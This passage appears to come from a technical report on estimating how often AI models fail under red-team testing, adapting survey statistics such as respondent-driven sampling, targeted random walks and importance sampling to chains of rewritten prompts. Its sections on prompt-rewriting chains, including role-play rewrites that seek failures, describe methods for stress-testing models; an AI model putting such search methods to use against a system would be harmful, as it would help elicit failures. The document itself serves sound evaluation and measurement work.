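Another approach makes assumptions about the population and accepts some bias in return for less variance. In *Model-Based Inferences from Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, Rapley and Welsh (2008) model how many squares are occupied, how many networks they form, how large the networks are and how many animals each contains. They use prior distributions to build in the assumption that the population is sparse and clustered. They then simulate many complete populations consistent with the sample and base the estimate on their totals.

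Rapley and Welsh compared this model with the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator on simulated maps of 400 squares. With 10 initial squares, the variance of the errors was 8,618 for the model and 16,884 for Horvitz-Thompson; with 15, the variances were 7,265 and 13,750. But the model's intervals were too narrow. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the estimate should contain the true total about 95% of the time, but the model's did so only 81% of the time with 10 initial squares and 86% with 15. Rapley and Welsh attribute this mainly to treating a skewed distribution as normal.

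The comparison also favours the model because the model generated the maps. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates were on average 87 and 47 too high, far more than chance would explain for an unbiased estimator. The simulation may therefore have left out samples that found nothing. The model was also sensitive to its prior. With 15 initial squares, a prior that put more weight on fewer occupied squares raised the model's average underestimate from 30 to 90.

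The model also assumes that networks have similar expected sizes, which is doubtful for AI failures. *A Mixture Model for Rare and Clustered Populations Under Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Gonçalves and Moura, 2016) allows units in different clusters to differ and reports good results on simulated data and a waterfowl survey.

Meeden and Qureshi assume less, since the only prior in their method is a Beta(1, 90) distribution for the share of units that are non-zero. On all 12 of their test populations, the method's average absolute error was 27% to 82% lower than that of the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. They had not used six of those populations to develop the method. Its upper limits, meant to exceed the true total 95% of the time, did so 89% to 100% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for the standard method. But these figures cover only samples with at least three non-zero units,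 a restriction that excluded up to a third of the samples from some populations.

For yes-or-no failures, their method makes little use of the follow-up tests. Every failure has the value 1, so the only unknown is the number of failures. The method estimates this number from the failures in the initial sample and uses the follow-up results only to set a minimum for it. If a tester's initial 1,000 prompts from the pool of 100,000 include one failure, and follow-up tests find the other 49 in its group, the method estimates a failure rate of 0.20%. This matches the true rate, whereas Horvitz-Thompson gives 0.13%.

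The match is partly luck. The prior has a mean of 1.1%, which suits wildlife maps on which a few percent of squares are occupied. If the initial sample of 1,000 contains no failures, the same calculation gives about 0.09% whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. Meeden and Qureshi excluded this case from their tests. A tester who expects very rare failures needs a different prior, and the estimate would depend mostly on that choice because the initial sample would contain so few failures.

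## Respondent-driven sampling and its estimators

Adaptive cluster sampling starts with a random sample, so the surveyor needs a list of the population to draw from. Many populations have no such list. In *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Heckathorn (1997) calls a population hidden if it has no list and its members could face trouble if identified. People who inject drugs are the standard example. Respondent-driven sampling, which Heckathorn introduced, reaches such people through others they know.

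*Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Salganik and Heckathorn, 2004) explains why the obvious alternatives work badly. If 1% of a city's residents belong to a hidden population, finding 500 of them by random phone calls would take about 50,000 interviews, and many would not admit to a stranger that they belong. Recruiting at treatment centres is cheaper, but an earlier study in San Francisco found that drug injectors outside treatment were twice as likely to have HIV as those in it. The choice of method can greatly change the estimate. In a sample from San Francisco's musicians' union, 81.6% of jazz musicians had had their work played on the radio, whereas the respondent-driven estimate for the city's jazz musicians was 31.4%. The true figure is unknown, so the comparison doesn't prove the second estimate right, but union members are probably more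 successful than other musicians.

### Seeds, coupons and waves

Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers choose 2 to 10 members of the population whom they can already reach. These people are the seeds, and the researchers try to make them as varied as possible.
2. They interview each seed and ask how many other members of the population he or she knows.
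3. They give each seed a few numbered coupons, typically three, to pass on to other members.
4. Anyone who comes in with a coupon gets the same interview and some coupons of their own. The seeds' recruits form wave 1, their recruits form wave 2, and so on until the sample is large enough.

Participants receive one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit. The coupon numbers show who recruited whom. Because of the payments, the researchers have to check that recruits belong to the population and that nobody enrols twice.

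The population forms a graph in which a link joins any two people who could recruit each other. The interviewers ask about contacts to learn each person's degree, which is their number of links.

Respondent-driven sampling is a kind of snowball sampling, an older technique in which participants lead researchers to further participants. In an ordinary snowball sample, the researchers try to include everyone a participant knows, so the sample fills up with people close to the seeds. With ten seeds and a target of 500 people, the sample reaches its target in the second wave if everyone brings in seven new people, but not until the fifth if everyone brings in two. Limiting the number of coupons each participant can hand out takes the sample further from the seeds. One coupon each would take it further still, but a chain would end as soon as one person failed to recruit anybody. Coupons also let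 participants recruit their contacts without naming them to the researchers.

Both kinds of sample over-represent people with many contacts, because there are more ways to reach them. Many statisticians thought this made unbiased estimates from snowball samples impossible. Heckathorn's original paper used the plain sample shares as estimates, under assumptions that Gile and colleagues call "quite heroic". Salganik and Heckathorn then worked out how strongly the method favours well-connected people, which lets researchers correct for the bias.

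### Why selection is proportional to degree

Their argument simplifies the procedure to a random walk, in which a single chain moves through the graph. Each participant recruits one contact, chosen at random, and the chain can return to someone it has already visited.

Let dᵢ be the degree of person i, and let D be the sum of everyone's degrees. Suppose that at some step the chain is at each person j with probability dⱼ/D. Person j picks each contact with probability 1/dⱼ, so the probability that the chain now crosses the link from j to a particular contact i is

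dⱼ/D × 1/dⱼ = 1/D

This probability is the same for every link in either direction. Since dᵢ links lead to person i, the chain is at i on the next step with probability dᵢ/D. So if the selection probabilities are proportional to degree at one step, they stay that way at every later step.

If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins any two people, these are the only probabilities that stay the same from one step to the next. A chain that starts with different probabilities gradually approaches these if the graph also contains a triangle, meaning three people who all know each other, as almost any large social graph does.

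For example, in a graph of four people, A knows B, C and D, and B and C also know each other. The degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so in the long run the chain should be at A 37.5% of the time. A chain that starts at D must be at A after one step and cannot be there after two. The chance of being at A is about 34% after ten steps and 37.4% after 20, by which point the starting place hardly matters. If B and C did not know each other, there would be no triangle, and the chain would return to A on every second step forever.

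Real studies almost always have fewer than 20 waves, and often five or fewer, according to *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010). But if researchers happen to pick seeds with probability proportional to degree, the selection probabilities are right from the start, so the chain doesn't need many waves to correct them. Salganik and Heckathorn thought this was closer to real practice than picking seeds at random, because the people researchers already know tend to be well connected.

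### Weighting by 1/degree

Once the selection probabilities are known, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator applies, with dᵢ/D as the probability of drawing person i. The researchers don't know D, but it is the same for everyone, so it cancels if they divide the estimated number of people with the trait by the estimated number of people. This gives the estimator in Volz and Heckathorn's *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* (2008):

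μ̂ = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

Both sums run over the sample, and yᵢ is 1 if person i has the trait and 0 otherwise. For a single draw, the average value of y/d is

Σ (dᵢ/D) × (yᵢ/dᵢ) = Σyᵢ/D

with the sum now running over the whole population of N people. In the same way, the average value of 1/d is N/D. Dividing the first by the second gives Σyᵢ/N, the share of the population with the trait. The estimator doesn't require the population's size. It also gives the same answer if everyone overstates their number of contacts by the same factor.

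Suppose 20% of a population of 1,000 have a trait. These 200 people have degree 10, and the other 800 have degree 5. Those with the trait have 2,000 of the 6,000 link ends, so they make up a third of the sample on average. In a sample of 300, that is 100 people with the trait and 200 without. The weighted share is

(100 × 1/10) / (100 × 1/10 + 200 × 1/5) = 10/50 = 20%

The same weights correct the average degree. The unweighted sample average is 6.7, while the weighted average is 300/50 = 6, which matches the true population average.

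The estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning its bias shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The top and bottom of the fraction are each right on average, up to the same constant, but the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With a single draw, the weights cancel and the estimate is either 0 or 1, so it averages 33% in this example. If the draws are independent, the average is 26% with two draws, 21% with ten and 20.1% with 100. Volz and Heckathorn put the bias on the order of 1/n, which is negligible in a sample of a few hundred. Successive recruits also tend to resemble each other, so the estimate is less precise than one from the same number of independent draws.

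Volz and Heckathorn applied the estimator to 264 jazz musicians in New York. Union members made up 39.9% of the sample, but the weighted estimate was 23.8%. The formula implies that union members had about 1.7 times as many contacts as the average musician. The estimator also works for quantities other than yes-or-no traits, such as age. Weighting lowered the musicians' estimated average age from 45.5 to 43.0.

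### What has to be true

The degree-proportional result depends on assumptions about the graph, the participants and the sampling:

- Links are mutual, so if one person can recruit another, the reverse is also possible. Otherwise a person's chance of selection depends on how many people would recruit them, which may differ from the number they say they could recruit.
- Participants choose at random among their contacts. Volz and Heckathorn note that other ways of choosing do no harm if they are unrelated to degree and to the trait under study.
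- Participants report their degrees accurately, or at least are all wrong by the same factor.
- The graph is connected. In practice the estimate covers only the largest connected part, but this usually includes nearly everyone. In a purely random graph with an average of five links per person, it includes 99%. Salganik and Heckathorn advise against using the method for groups such as tax evaders, who don't have much contact with each other.
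- Sampling is with replacement, so the chain can select the same person twice. Real studies don't allow this, but it makes little difference if the sample is a small share of the population.
- The chains are long enough to forget their seeds. This takes longer when people with the trait mostly know others who have it. Researchers often leave the seeds themselves out of the estimate, but that doesn't remove the seeds' influence on the early recruits.

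In the random walk model, each participant also recruits only one person, whereas real participants can recruit several. Gile and Handcock (2009), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, note that real recruitment differs from the model in several known ways and show through simulations that some of these differences can cause substantial bias.

### Counting links between groups

Salganik and Heckathorn's own estimator, which is older than the one with 1/degree weights, uses the links between people with and without the trait. Call the two groups A and B. Let N_A be the number of people in group A, D_A their average degree, and C_AB the share of their links that lead to group B. The number of links between the groups is then N_A × D_A × C_AB. Counting the same links from the other side gives N_B × D_B × C_BA. Setting the two equal and solving for A's share of the population gives

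D_B C_BA / (D_A C_AB + D_B C_BA)

Salganik and Heckathorn illustrate this with a small population of circles and diamonds. The circles have four links each on average, and a quarter of these lead to diamonds. The diamonds have three each, and half of these lead to circles. The share of circles is 3 × 0.5/(4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5), or 60%.

In a real study, researchers estimate C_AB as the share of people recruited by group A who belong to group B. This is reasonable because a random walk is equally likely to cross any link, so the recruitments are like a random sample of links. They estimate the average degrees with the harmonic mean, the same correction that turned 6.7 into 6 above.

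With a single chain, this estimator and Volz and Heckathorn's give almost the same answer. A chain that crosses from A to B has to return to A before it can cross to B again, so the numbers of crossings in the two directions differ by at most one. When they are equal, the two formulas give the same estimate. The estimates can differ more when recruitment branches or there are many seeds.

Bad seeds are one reason to prefer the older estimator. In the population of 1,000, suppose 40% of the links from people with the trait lead to people without it. That is 800 links, which is 20% of the links from the other group. If too many seeds have the trait, the sample of 300 might contain 150 people with it instead of 100. The 1/degree weights then give 15/45, or 33%. But the crossing rates and average degrees within each group may be unaffected, and the older formula still gives

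5 × 0.2 / (10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.2) = 20%

This works only if the members of each group in the sample have typical links for their group. Gile and colleagues add that the older estimator depends more heavily on recruitment being random and varies a lot when one group is a very small part of the sample. That is a serious drawback for rare traits, because if only two people in a sample of 1,000 have the trait, the estimate depends heavily on whom those two recruited. Gile and Handcock found that the 1/degree weights did better in almost all of their simulations.

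### When the sample uses up the population

Both estimators assume that the chain can return to people it has already visited. Real studies interview each person once, and some reach a large part of the population. Well-connected people tend to enter the sample early, so later recruits come increasingly from the less connected. The inclusion probabilities then differ less than the degrees do. A study that reaches everybody has an inclusion probability of 1 for each person and needs no weights.

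Gile models this as successive sampling. Each new participant comes from the people not yet in the sample, with probability proportional to degree. In the population of 1,000, a sample of 500 would include about 70% of the people with degree 10 and 45% of those with degree 5. The people with degree 10 are therefore 1.55 times as likely to be included, but the 1/degree weights are correct only if they are twice as likely. The table shows the resulting estimates for a sample of 500 from populations of different sizes, all with the same mix of people and a true share of 20%.

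| Population size | Share of sample with the trait | 1/degree weights | Successive-sampling weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 27.9% | 16.2% | 20% |
| 2,500 | 31.4% | 18.6% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 33.3% | 20.0% | 20% |

The 1/degree weights overcorrect when the sample is a large part of the population. Gile and colleagues cite a study that found very little bias from this source when samples were up to 20% of the population. In the table's example, one group has twice as many contacts as the other, and a 20% sample gives an error of 1.4 percentage points. If the two groups had similar numbers of contacts, the weights would hardly affect the estimate.

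Successive sampling has no simple formula for the inclusion probabilities, and they depend on the degrees of people outside the sample, which the researchers don't know. Gile's method estimates both together by simulation, given the population's size:

1. Start by assuming that inclusion probabilities are proportional to degree.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how many people in the population have each degree.
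3. Simulate many successive samples from that estimated population, and record how often people of each degree enter the sample. These frequencies are the new inclusion probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then weight each participant by 1 divided by their inclusion probability.

Gile recommends three rounds with at least 2,000 simulated samples in each. The resulting estimator is a compromise between two simpler ones. It equals the plain sample mean when the sample contains the whole population, and it approaches Volz and Heckathorn's estimator as the population becomes very large.

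Gile tested the method on simulated samples of 500 from populations of 525 to 1,000, in which 20% of people were infected. When the population size was known, the estimates had almost no bias unless infected people had half as many contacts as others. The mean squared error was lower than with 1/degree weights in every setting tried.

But researchers seldom know the size of a hidden population. If they assumed that the population of 1,000 had 750 members, the method would estimate the trait's prevalence at about 22%, and if they assumed 1,250, at about 19%. Both estimates are closer to the truth than the 16.2% from the 1/degree weights. In Gile's simulations, too, using a moderately wrong size was usually better than making no correction.

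When nobody knows the population size, researchers can repeat the calculation for a range of values. Gile did this for a survey of drug users in a Caribbean city. The estimated HIV prevalence ranged from 6.2% if the city had 301 drug users to 9.6% if it had 6,000. The 1/degree weights gave 9.7%.

In a survey of men who have sex with men in the same city, coupons stopped coming back after 270 interviews, short of the target of 300. Gile takes this as a sign that the study had reached most of the men who were both connected to the others and willing to take part. If so, prevalence was over 1.5 percentage points higher than the 7.8% estimated with 1/degree weights.

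Successive sampling corrects only for sampling without replacement. It still requires accurate degrees, mutual links and random recruitment, and Gile claims only that it handles badly chosen seeds no worse than the 1/degree weights do.

### Following links from everyone

Adaptive cluster sampling follows links only from units that meet the condition, so a failing unit's inclusion probability depends on how many other failures are connected to it. In respondent-driven sampling, every participant gets recruitment coupons, whether or not they have the trait. A person's chance of selection therefore depends on their degree, which they can report. The seeds don't have to be a random sample because their influence fades as the recruitment chains grow longer. However, the estimate is no longer design-unbiased, and it is approximately right only if the graph and the participants satisfy the model's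 assumptions.

A red-teaming loop that follows up only its failures doesn't recruit in this way. Even if the tester recorded every prompt's degree, weighting by 1/degree would not correct the loop's failure rate.

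## Where respondent-driven estimates break, in surveys and in prompt chains

The 1/degree weights rely on recruitment behaving like a random walk. Researchers have mostly tested what happens when it doesn't by simulating surveys on artificial networks, where they know the true answer.

### Separated groups and branching chains

The seeds affect the sample for more waves when people with the trait mostly know each other. Let λ be the chance that a recruit has the trait if the recruiter has it, minus the chance if the recruiter does not. In the earlier population of 1,000, those chances are 60% and 20%, so λ is 0.4. The share of recruits with the trait approaches a third in the long run, and each wave multiplies the remaining gap by λ. If every seed has the trait, so do 60% of the first wave, 44% of the second, 38% of the third and 35% of the fourth.

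This takes much longer when the groups are more separated. Suppose half the population has the trait and 90% of everyone's contacts belong to their own group, so that λ is 0.8. If all the seeds have the trait, 66% of the fifth wave and 55% of the tenth will have it too. Many real studies have stopped by the fifth wave. Gile and Handcock used simulations to examine this kind of seed bias, along with preferences about whom to recruit and samples that include more than half of the population.

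Separation also makes estimates less precise, because recruits resemble their recruiters. Two people k recruitments apart have a correlation of λᵏ. In a long single chain, this multiplies the variance by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is 2.3 when λ is 0.4 and 9 when λ is 0.8.

Branching can reduce precision even further. If each person recruits m others, wave w has mʷ members, and ordinary sampling noise contributes a variance of roughly 1/mʷ. But all those members descend from a few early participants, whose influence contributes a variance of roughly λ²ʷ. If mλ² is below 1, the total variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, as usual, but if mλ² is above 1, the early participants' influence dominates and the variance falls more slowly. The statistician Karl Rohe derived this threshold in 2019. It is λ = 0.71 when each person recruits two others and 0.58 when each recruits three.

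The table gives the design effect for a survey that grows from one randomly chosen seed, compared with independent draws:

| Recruits per person | λ | 127 people | 511 people | 1,023 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 25 | 48 | 64 |

In the last row, 1,023 interviews are about as informative as 16 independent draws. Doubling the sample reduces the variance by only about a third. Using eight independent seeds with 127 people each would reduce the design effect to 25.

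The usual confidence intervals don't reflect this. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Nesterko and Blitzstein, 2012) summarises a study in which Goel and Salganik simulated surveys under conditions that favoured the 1/degree estimator. The standard method often greatly underestimated the variance, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

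Nesterko and Blitzstein also compared the weighted estimate with the plain sample mean. They gave each member of a simulated population a number, such as a height, and drew samples of 300 from networks of 1,000 or 3,000 people. The weights nearly always helped when people with more contacts tended to have higher numbers. But when people simply tended to know others with similar numbers, the plain mean had lower bias and variance in every setting.

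The design probably explains part of the second result. The numbers followed a symmetric bell curve, so people near the middle had the most contacts, and over-sampling them does little harm to an estimate of the mean. The 1/degree weights give extra influence to the few people at the extremes. The result shows that weights can add variance, but it doesn't justify using the plain mean for a trait that is more common among well-connected people.

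### Preferences about whom to recruit

Differential recruitment occurs when participants prefer to recruit some of their contacts over others. Tomas and Gile (2010), in *The Effect of Differential Recruitment, Non-response and Non-recruitment on Estimators*, simulated it on networks of 1,000 people, of whom 200 were infected. Each simulated survey had ten seeds, two coupons per person and usually 200 participants. They ran 1,000 surveys per setting and compared five estimators, including the plain infected share of the sample, the 1/degree weights and Gile's successive-sampling weights. None of the estimators corrected for recruitment preferences. When participants favoured infected contacts, the other four estimates rose by about as much as the plain share.

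The error can be large. Suppose everyone in the population of 1,000 is twice as likely to pick a given contact with the trait as a given contact without it. In the long run, 57% of the sample has the trait. The 1/degree weights reduce the estimate to 40%, which is still twice the true share of 20%.

If researchers know the strength of the preference, φ (2 in this example), they can calculate the right weights. A person's long-run selection probability is proportional to φd₁ + d₀, where d₁ is the number of their contacts who have the trait and d₀ is the number who don't. If the person has the trait, this sum is multiplied by φ. Someone with the trait has six contacts with it and four without, which gives 2 × (2 × 6 + 4) = 32. Someone without the trait has one contact with it and four without, which gives 2 × 1 + 4 = 6. Weights of 1/32 and 1/6 bring the estimate back to 20%.

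In *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026) extend this to several preferences at once, such as for older people and for people close to the recruiter's own age. They estimate the strength of each preference by comparing the people recruited with the contacts their recruiters could have chosen. They tested the method on simulated surveys of 200 people, in populations where 16% to 17% were infected. The table gives typical errors (root-mean-square) in percentage points. The middle estimator, by Lu, uses participants' reports of how many of their contacts are infected but does not model preferences.

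| Separation by age | Recruitment preferences | 1/degree weights | Lu's estimator | Multivariate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 11.2 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| High | High | 15.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from asking about contacts at all, since Lu's estimator already halves the error. The multivariate model also needs the relevant characteristics of each individual contact, including those nobody recruited. Reinoso and colleagues applied it to a survey of 375 Venezuelans in Santiago, but the survey had recorded only how many contacts fell into each age group and gender, so they had to simulate the individual contacts.

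Another remedy is to stop participants from choosing whom to recruit. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) asked Bangladeshi garment workers for the phone numbers of other garment workers in their call logs. In one arm of the experiment, the researchers called the contacts each worker felt most comfortable referring. In the other, they picked numbers from the list at random.

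Because these workers are not normally a hidden population, the researchers could compare the results with a conventional 2017 survey of 1,500 workers. They checked whether the 95% intervals for six characteristics, such as age and marital status, contained the 2017 figures:

| Recruitment | Standard intervals | Intervals from resampled chains |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' preferred contacts | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
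| Random contacts | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Random selection reduced the average error by 14% to 20%, but it added only one successful interval in each column. Changing how the intervals were calculated added four. The new calculation resamples whole recruitment chains, which preserves the resemblance between recruiters and recruits and gives wider intervals. The comparison is weakened by possible changes in the workforce since 2017, and it covers only men because the network among women was too disconnected.

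### When people with the trait recruit more

Participants can also differ in how many people they recruit, which Tomas and Gile call recruitment effectiveness. In one setting, infected people passed on each coupon with probability 0.9 and uninfected people with probability 0.6. This raised the share of infected people in the sample, along with the 1/degree and successive-sampling estimates.

If the same probabilities apply to the population of 1,000 and each person gets two coupons, people with the trait recruit 1.8 others on average and the rest recruit 1.2. After many waves, 40% of recruits have the trait instead of 33%, and weighting by 1/degree gives an estimate of 25% instead of 20%.

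Salganik and Heckathorn's estimator, which counts crossings between the groups, works better because it depends on whom each group recruits, not how many. It still gives 20% here. In Tomas and Gile's simulations, it performed well in samples of 200, but in samples of 500, half of the population, it was substantially wrong in the opposite direction.

The 2026 corrections don't solve this problem. Reinoso and colleagues model which contact a recruiter chooses, given that he or she recruits someone. Visokay and colleagues randomised the choice, but only 70% of the men who had suitable contacts agreed to share their numbers, so some workers still recruited nobody.

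Some survey designs make recruitment unequal on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Weltz, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use accumulating results to decide which coupons each participant gets, so as to maximise a total such as the number of participants who agree to an HIV test. Their rule is a form of Thompson sampling, the method that CART uses to choose risk categories. They warn that standard confidence intervals can fail when sampling depends on earlier results, and they derive new intervals that account for this. Their theory requires every permitted coupon allocation to always have at least a small chance of being used.

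### When a language model does the recruiting

In a chain of rewritten prompts, each prompt "recruits" the next through the model that rewrites it. All the assumptions behind the degree weights then become harder to defend:

| Assumption in a survey | In a chain of rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
| People choose at random among their contacts | The rewriting model strongly favours some rewrites, and its instructions change which ones |
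| People know their degree | Nobody can count the prompts that the model might write from a given parent |
| Links are mutual | The model may often turn A into B but hardly ever B into A |
| The network is connected | Rewrites tend to keep the parent's topic and language |
| Everyone gets coupons | Usually only failures get follow-up tests |

One-way links alone can badly bias an estimate, even if the tester follows up every prompt. Suppose 5% of real prompts use role-play and 10% of those fail, while 0.1% of plain prompts fail, so about 0.6% of all real prompts fail. If the rewriting model turns a plain prompt into role-play 90% of the time and removes the role-play only 10% of the time, 90% of the prompts in the chain will use role-play. The measured failure rate will then be about 9%, fifteen times the true rate.

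Following up only failures is the most extreme form of unequal recruitment effectiveness. In the population of 1,000, if only people with the trait recruited, 60% of recruits would have it, because 60% of the contacts of people with the trait also have it. Weighting by 1/degree would reduce this to 43%, still more than twice the true share. The estimator based on crossings would not work at all, because people without the trait would recruit nobody, so there would be no crossings from their side to count.

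In the pool of 100,000 prompts, a failure-only loop settles at a failure rate of 45%. Suppose each border prompt, which links only to failures, has a degree of 50. Even if the tester knew this and the failing prompts' degree of 109, the degree-weighted estimate would be 27%, when the true rate is 0.2%. The weights only change the relative shares of failing and border prompts in the estimate. They can't account for the other 99,560 prompts, which pass and never enter the chain.

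### Walks with a known long-run distribution

A tester can repair the chain by sometimes refusing to move. The Metropolis-Hastings method, which physicists introduced in 1953 and Hastings generalised in 1970, turns a rewriting process into a walk with a long-run distribution of the tester's choice. Let π(x) be the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution, and let q(x→y) be the probability that the rewriting model turns x into y. From prompt x, the tester generates a rewrite y and accepts it with probability

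min(1, π(y)q(y→x) / (π(x)q(x→y)))

If the tester rejects y, the walk stays at x for another step, and x counts again.

This works because π(x)q(x→y) times the acceptance probability equals the smaller of π(x)q(x→y) and π(y)q(y→x), which is the same for a move from y to x. If the walk's position follows π at one step, moves in either direction between any two prompts are equally likely, so it follows π at the next step too. As with the random walk in a survey, the network has to be connected for the walk to reach this distribution from any start.

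If the tester treats each style in the role-play example as a single state, they would accept a move from plain to role-play with probability (0.05 × 0.1)/(0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.6%, and would always accept the reverse move. Role-play would then make up 5% of the walk, as it does in real use.

For actual prompts, the tester needs the probability that the rewriting model would turn x into exactly y, and the probability that it would turn y into exactly x. The tester can calculate both if the model's word probabilities are available. The calculation is much easier with a fixed pool of prompts and a fixed list of neighbours for each. The walk then picks a random neighbour y of the current prompt x and moves to it with probability min(1, dₓ/d_y), where dₓ and d_y are the numbers of neighbours of x and y.

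A walk that follows the reference distribution visits failures only as often as they occur there. In the pool, 1,000 steps would include two visits to failing prompts on average, the same as 1,000 random draws, but the estimate would usually be less precise because successive prompts resemble each other. A tester with a list of the pool might as well draw from it at random.

Thompson, who introduced adaptive cluster sampling, later proposed targeted walks, which favour some units by a factor that the researcher chooses. Let w(x) be c if prompt x fails and 1 if it passes. The acceptance probability becomes

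min(1, π(y)w(y)q(y→x) / (π(x)w(x)q(x→y)))

If the prevalence is p, failures make up cp/(cp + 1 − p) of the walk in the long run. With p at 0.2% and c at 500, that is half of all steps. To undo the bias, the tester divides each visit to a failure by c. After F visits to failures and P visits to passes, the estimated prevalence is

(F/c) / (F/c + P)

For example, 5,000 visits of each kind give 10/5,010, or 0.2%. The target rate is no longer an unknown mixture of the search method and the model's behaviour, because the tester chose c.

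This method has two drawbacks. The tester has to run every proposed prompt before accepting or rejecting it, so rejected moves use up tests. A large c also makes the walk slow to leave a group of failures. In the pool, 60 of a failing prompt's 109 neighbours pass, but if those neighbours have as many links as it does, the walk accepts a move to one of them only once in 500 tries. It therefore leaves the group about once every 900 steps. A walk of 10,000 steps would contain only five or six separate stays among failures, and with so few, the estimate would be very uncertain.

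### When the walk never reaches the other failures

Suppose half of the 100,000 prompts are in English and half in French. One of the four groups of failures is in English and three are in French, so the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.3%. The rewriting model never translates, so a targeted walk that starts in English will settle at an estimate of 0.1%, half the true prevalence. Running it longer or changing c won't help. Other walks that start in English will settle at about the same estimate, which makes it look reliable.

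If one rewrite in a million did switch language, the theory would guarantee the right answer eventually, but a walk of 10,000 steps would have about a 1% chance of proposing the switch. Starting many walks from random prompts would reveal the problem here, because the French walks would converge to a different estimate. It would not reveal a small region if none of the random starts landed in it.

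Walks over a model's outputs can have the same problem. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used one to study how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They kept the prompt fixed, and at each step they cut the current story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result. The target distribution was proportional to each story's ordinary probability times e^(bφ), where φ is a readability score and b sets the strength of the bias. They increased b gradually, then combined the results from all the settings and divided out the bias.

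With about as many generated words as 4.2 million ordinary stories, this method estimated the frequency of scores that were orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could measure. Some estimates for the rarest scores were still changing substantially when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they trust those only to the right order of magnitude. They had no independent figures to check the estimates against.

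In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) ran such a check using events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as whether a particular word fragment appears anywhere in the output. At each position in an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Adding up the chosen fragment's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of how often outputs contain it, even if no sampled output does.

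The method of Dorman and colleagues produced no hits on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even though Yang and colleagues guided the walk with a score based on how likely the model was to write the target fragment. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small local changes between steps, which make isolated outputs hard to reach. Such changes can raise a readability score gradually, but an output either contains the fragment or doesn't.

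Yang and colleagues were testing the walk as a competitor to their own method, which changes the model's weights to make the event more common. A differently tuned walk might have done better. Still, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would turn up about ten times in a million ordinary samples, so a tester whose walk finds no failures can't conclude that their probability is below 10⁻⁵.

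## Importance sampling from a learned failure-prone distribution

Importance sampling draws each prompt independently from a distribution that favours likely failures, then weights the results to undo the bias. The tester must be able to calculate the chance of drawing each prompt, but doesn't need a walk that moves slowly between groups of failures.

### Weighting each result by P/Q

Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution. Let Q(x) be its probability under the proposal distribution, the one the tester actually draws from. The importance weight of the prompt is P(x)/Q(x). After n independent draws from Q, the estimated prevalence is

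μ̂ = (1/n) Σ cᵢP(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator in a form that doesn't require a list of the population. (Drawing from a fixed pool without replacement calls for different weights.)

It is unbiased for the same reason as before. If f(x) is the probability that prompt x fails when tested, a single draw contributes, on average,

Σ Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x)f(x) = μ

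which is the prevalence. Q cancels, so a bad proposal makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The cancellation requires Q(x) to be above zero for every prompt that users might send and that might fail. This is called the support condition.

In the pool of 100,000 prompts, suppose Q draws evenly from the 440 prompts in the four groups of failures and their borders. About 45% of the tests fail, and each failure has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/440) = 0.0044. With 1,000 tests, the standard error is 0.007 percentage points, compared with 0.141 for simple random sampling.

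### The best proposal, and why nobody has it

The variance of a single weighted result is

Σ P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) − μ²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least (Σ P(x)√f(x))², and it reaches that minimum when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove this for tests with random outcomes.

If every prompt either always or never fails, then √f equals f, and the best proposal is P(x)f(x)/μ. It draws only failures, each with a weight of exactly μ, so one test gives the correct failure rate. In the pool, that would mean drawing evenly from the 200 failures, each with a weight of 0.002, but a tester would already need the list of failures to do this. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that nobody can estimate the ideal proposal without knowing the failure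 probability. Testers can instead approximate the proposal, using either a model that takes little compute to predict failures or results from earlier tests.

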